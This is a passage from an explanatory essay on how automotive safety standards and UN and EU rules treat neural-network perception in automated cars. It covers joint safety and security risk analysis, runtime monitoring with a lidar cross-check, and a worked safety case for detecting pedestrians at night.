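None of the main standards and rules for automated cars appears to require neuron coverage, and most let the developer choose the tests. Much of what follows about them comes from the comparison in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026).

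ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation occurs, and whether a driver could still control the car. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. The standard's code coverage measures apply to the program that runs a neural network, and a single image can exercise nearly all of that code.

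A network can also miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function that is working as designed. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger them, such as dark clothing on an unlit road, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Pavlitska and colleagues report that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, so neither can require a measure of their neurons.

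ISO/PAS 8800 was written for machine learning in road vehicles and has been called the most comprehensive guidance of its kind. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. Attack tests would be one way to do the robustness testing. UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles, identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. A developer would find it hard to justify a claim that a network resists attacks without testing the network against them.

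The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on June 24, 2026, and they are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the proposal for the second text, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026), which addresses the concern that a vehicle may pass in simulation but fail on the road.

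The UN rules centre on the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. After approval, manufacturers must report critical occurrences on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told a UN meeting in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria. This approach is sensible because the best tests for the technology keep changing. But assessors must then judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough, and a company could present a high neuron coverage score as if it showed that the network rarely fails.

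According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN guidance on AI in vehicles recommends that a software update not significantly change a certified function without recertification. The effect of this recommendation depends largely on how "significantly" is defined, because a retrained network can behave differently on some images while its average accuracy barely changes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must take the Article 15 requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, so they reach carmakers only indirectly. Pavlitska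 and colleagues count automated driving among the Act's high-risk uses, which is too simple for cars because of this exemption.

### One weakness, two analyses

Car companies usually analyse accidents and attacks separately. Under ISO 26262, a safety team assesses how often a dangerous situation arises. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, a security team assesses how feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the weaknesses of neural networks don't fit neatly into either analysis, because the same sensitivity to small changes in input can cause an accident on its own or let an attacker cause one.

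Their remedy is a joint procedure in which the safety and security teams start from the same description of the system, here a camera network that passes a list of objects to the planner. Both teams rate the same five weaknesses (poor generalisation, slow computation, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness), one for safety and the other for security. For robustness, the safety analysis lists a crash or missed detection after a misclassification, with no driver to take over in a driverless car. The security analysis lists a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate the sticker's impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high.

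The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Those for implausible outputs, such as an obstacle that isn't there, are based on the assumption that a driver may regain control, although the procedure is also meant for driverless cars. Poisoning training data is rated as easy, which may be true for images from the internet but seems doubtful for a company that records its own.

Safety and security teams still have good reason to work together, because a fix for one team's problem can create a problem for the other. For example, if the safety team makes the car stop whenever its network is uncertain, that may prevent some accidents, but it also lets anyone block a street with a poster that confuses the network.

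### Watching the network while it drives

Pavlitska and colleagues list several countermeasures that work while the car is driving. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each image differs from the training data, much as surprise coverage does for test images, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Uncertainty estimation raises an alarm when the network's output is uncertain. Plausibility checks compare the output with physical common sense and would reject, for example, a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

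An alarm is useful only if the car can do something safe in response. Yoshida and Koopman describe two requirements. The car must recognise early that it has entered an unfamiliar situation and reach a temporarily safe state, and remote staff must have the skill and authority to get it out. They see most embarrassing robotaxi incidents as a failure to meet one or both requirements.

If a monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000, the car gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes, which is too often for it to stop each time. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more of the images that the network gets wrong.

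Monitors also catch implausible detections more easily than missed objects. A pedestrian floating in the air is easy to reject, but a missed pedestrian leaves what looks like an ordinary empty road. The best check for a missed pedestrian is a different sensor. If a camera network and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But heavy rain can affect both sensors, so their errors may be correlated. If the lidar misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if errors were independent.

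### A safety case for pedestrians at night

To see how these kinds of evidence fit together, suppose a company wants to support the claim that its current software release detects a pedestrian in the car's path from at least 25 metres away in all but one of 100,000 encounters on dry city streets at night, at speeds up to 30 mph.

The distance follows from physics. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

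$$13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 21.7 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, and brake tests on a track can confirm it. The failure rate is harder. With no late detections, the company would need about 300,000 independent encounters to show it directly, which only a simulator could provide. So it divides the claim in two: the camera network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and a lidar check catches at least 99% of those misses.

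| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | The night images draw varied responses from the network | Whether the responses are right |
| Attack tests | The listed attacks fail to hide a pedestrian | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Proofs | Small changes to given images don't remove the detection | Other images, larger changes |
| Scenario tests | The car stops in the staged encounters | Encounters that nobody staged |
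| Runtime monitoring | The lidar check catches misses by the camera | Misses by both |
| Road data | The whole car rarely injures pedestrians | Night driving, the current release |

Neuron coverage adds least to a safety case, because in most experiments it barely correlates with failures. Formal proofs of robustness are solid but limited to cases such as a small object detector under slight changes in brightness. A company that relies on such a proof would have to show separately that the result carries over to the much larger network in the car.

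Attack tests are better at disproving safety claims than confirming them. If a printed jacket hides its wearer from the camera network, any safety claim that covers attackers is false until the lidar check is shown to detect the same person. The company should also state whether its figure of one in 100,000 includes deliberate attacks. The figure should exclude them, because nobody can say how often an attacker will try.

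Waymo's road record on pedestrians in general is impressive, with seven crashes that injured a pedestrian where the human rate would have produced 93. But Waymo cannot adjust this comparison for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Its totals also combine all past software releases. A company in Waymo's position therefore could not use the comparison to support a claim about pedestrians at night.

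Daily driving can supply better evidence. Whenever the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera network missed, the company learns of a miss in a real scene without paying anyone to label the image. Over many nights, this gives an estimate of the camera's miss rate on the streets where the car drives. The company doesn't learn about pedestrians whom both sensors missed unless the car hits them or someone complains.

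The argument assumes, without support, that the pedestrians in the tests represent those the car will meet. The 3,000 encounters justify a rate of one in 1,000 only if they resemble a random sample of night-time encounters, but people selected them. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical robotaxi that hits a child on a sled in a crosswalk because nobody had trained it for that. A test suite without such a child would not reveal the problem, and neither would a proof about photographs of adults on foot. The lidar check may not catch 99% of such cases either, since an unusual shape near the ground might confuse both systems.

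The company can make the claim depend less on this step by limiting the car to 20 mph on unlit streets. At that speed it stops in about 11 metres, half the distance, so it has more time to detect whatever is in the road. A pedestrian unlike any in the tests is then more likely to survive if the car detects them late, but not if it never detects them.
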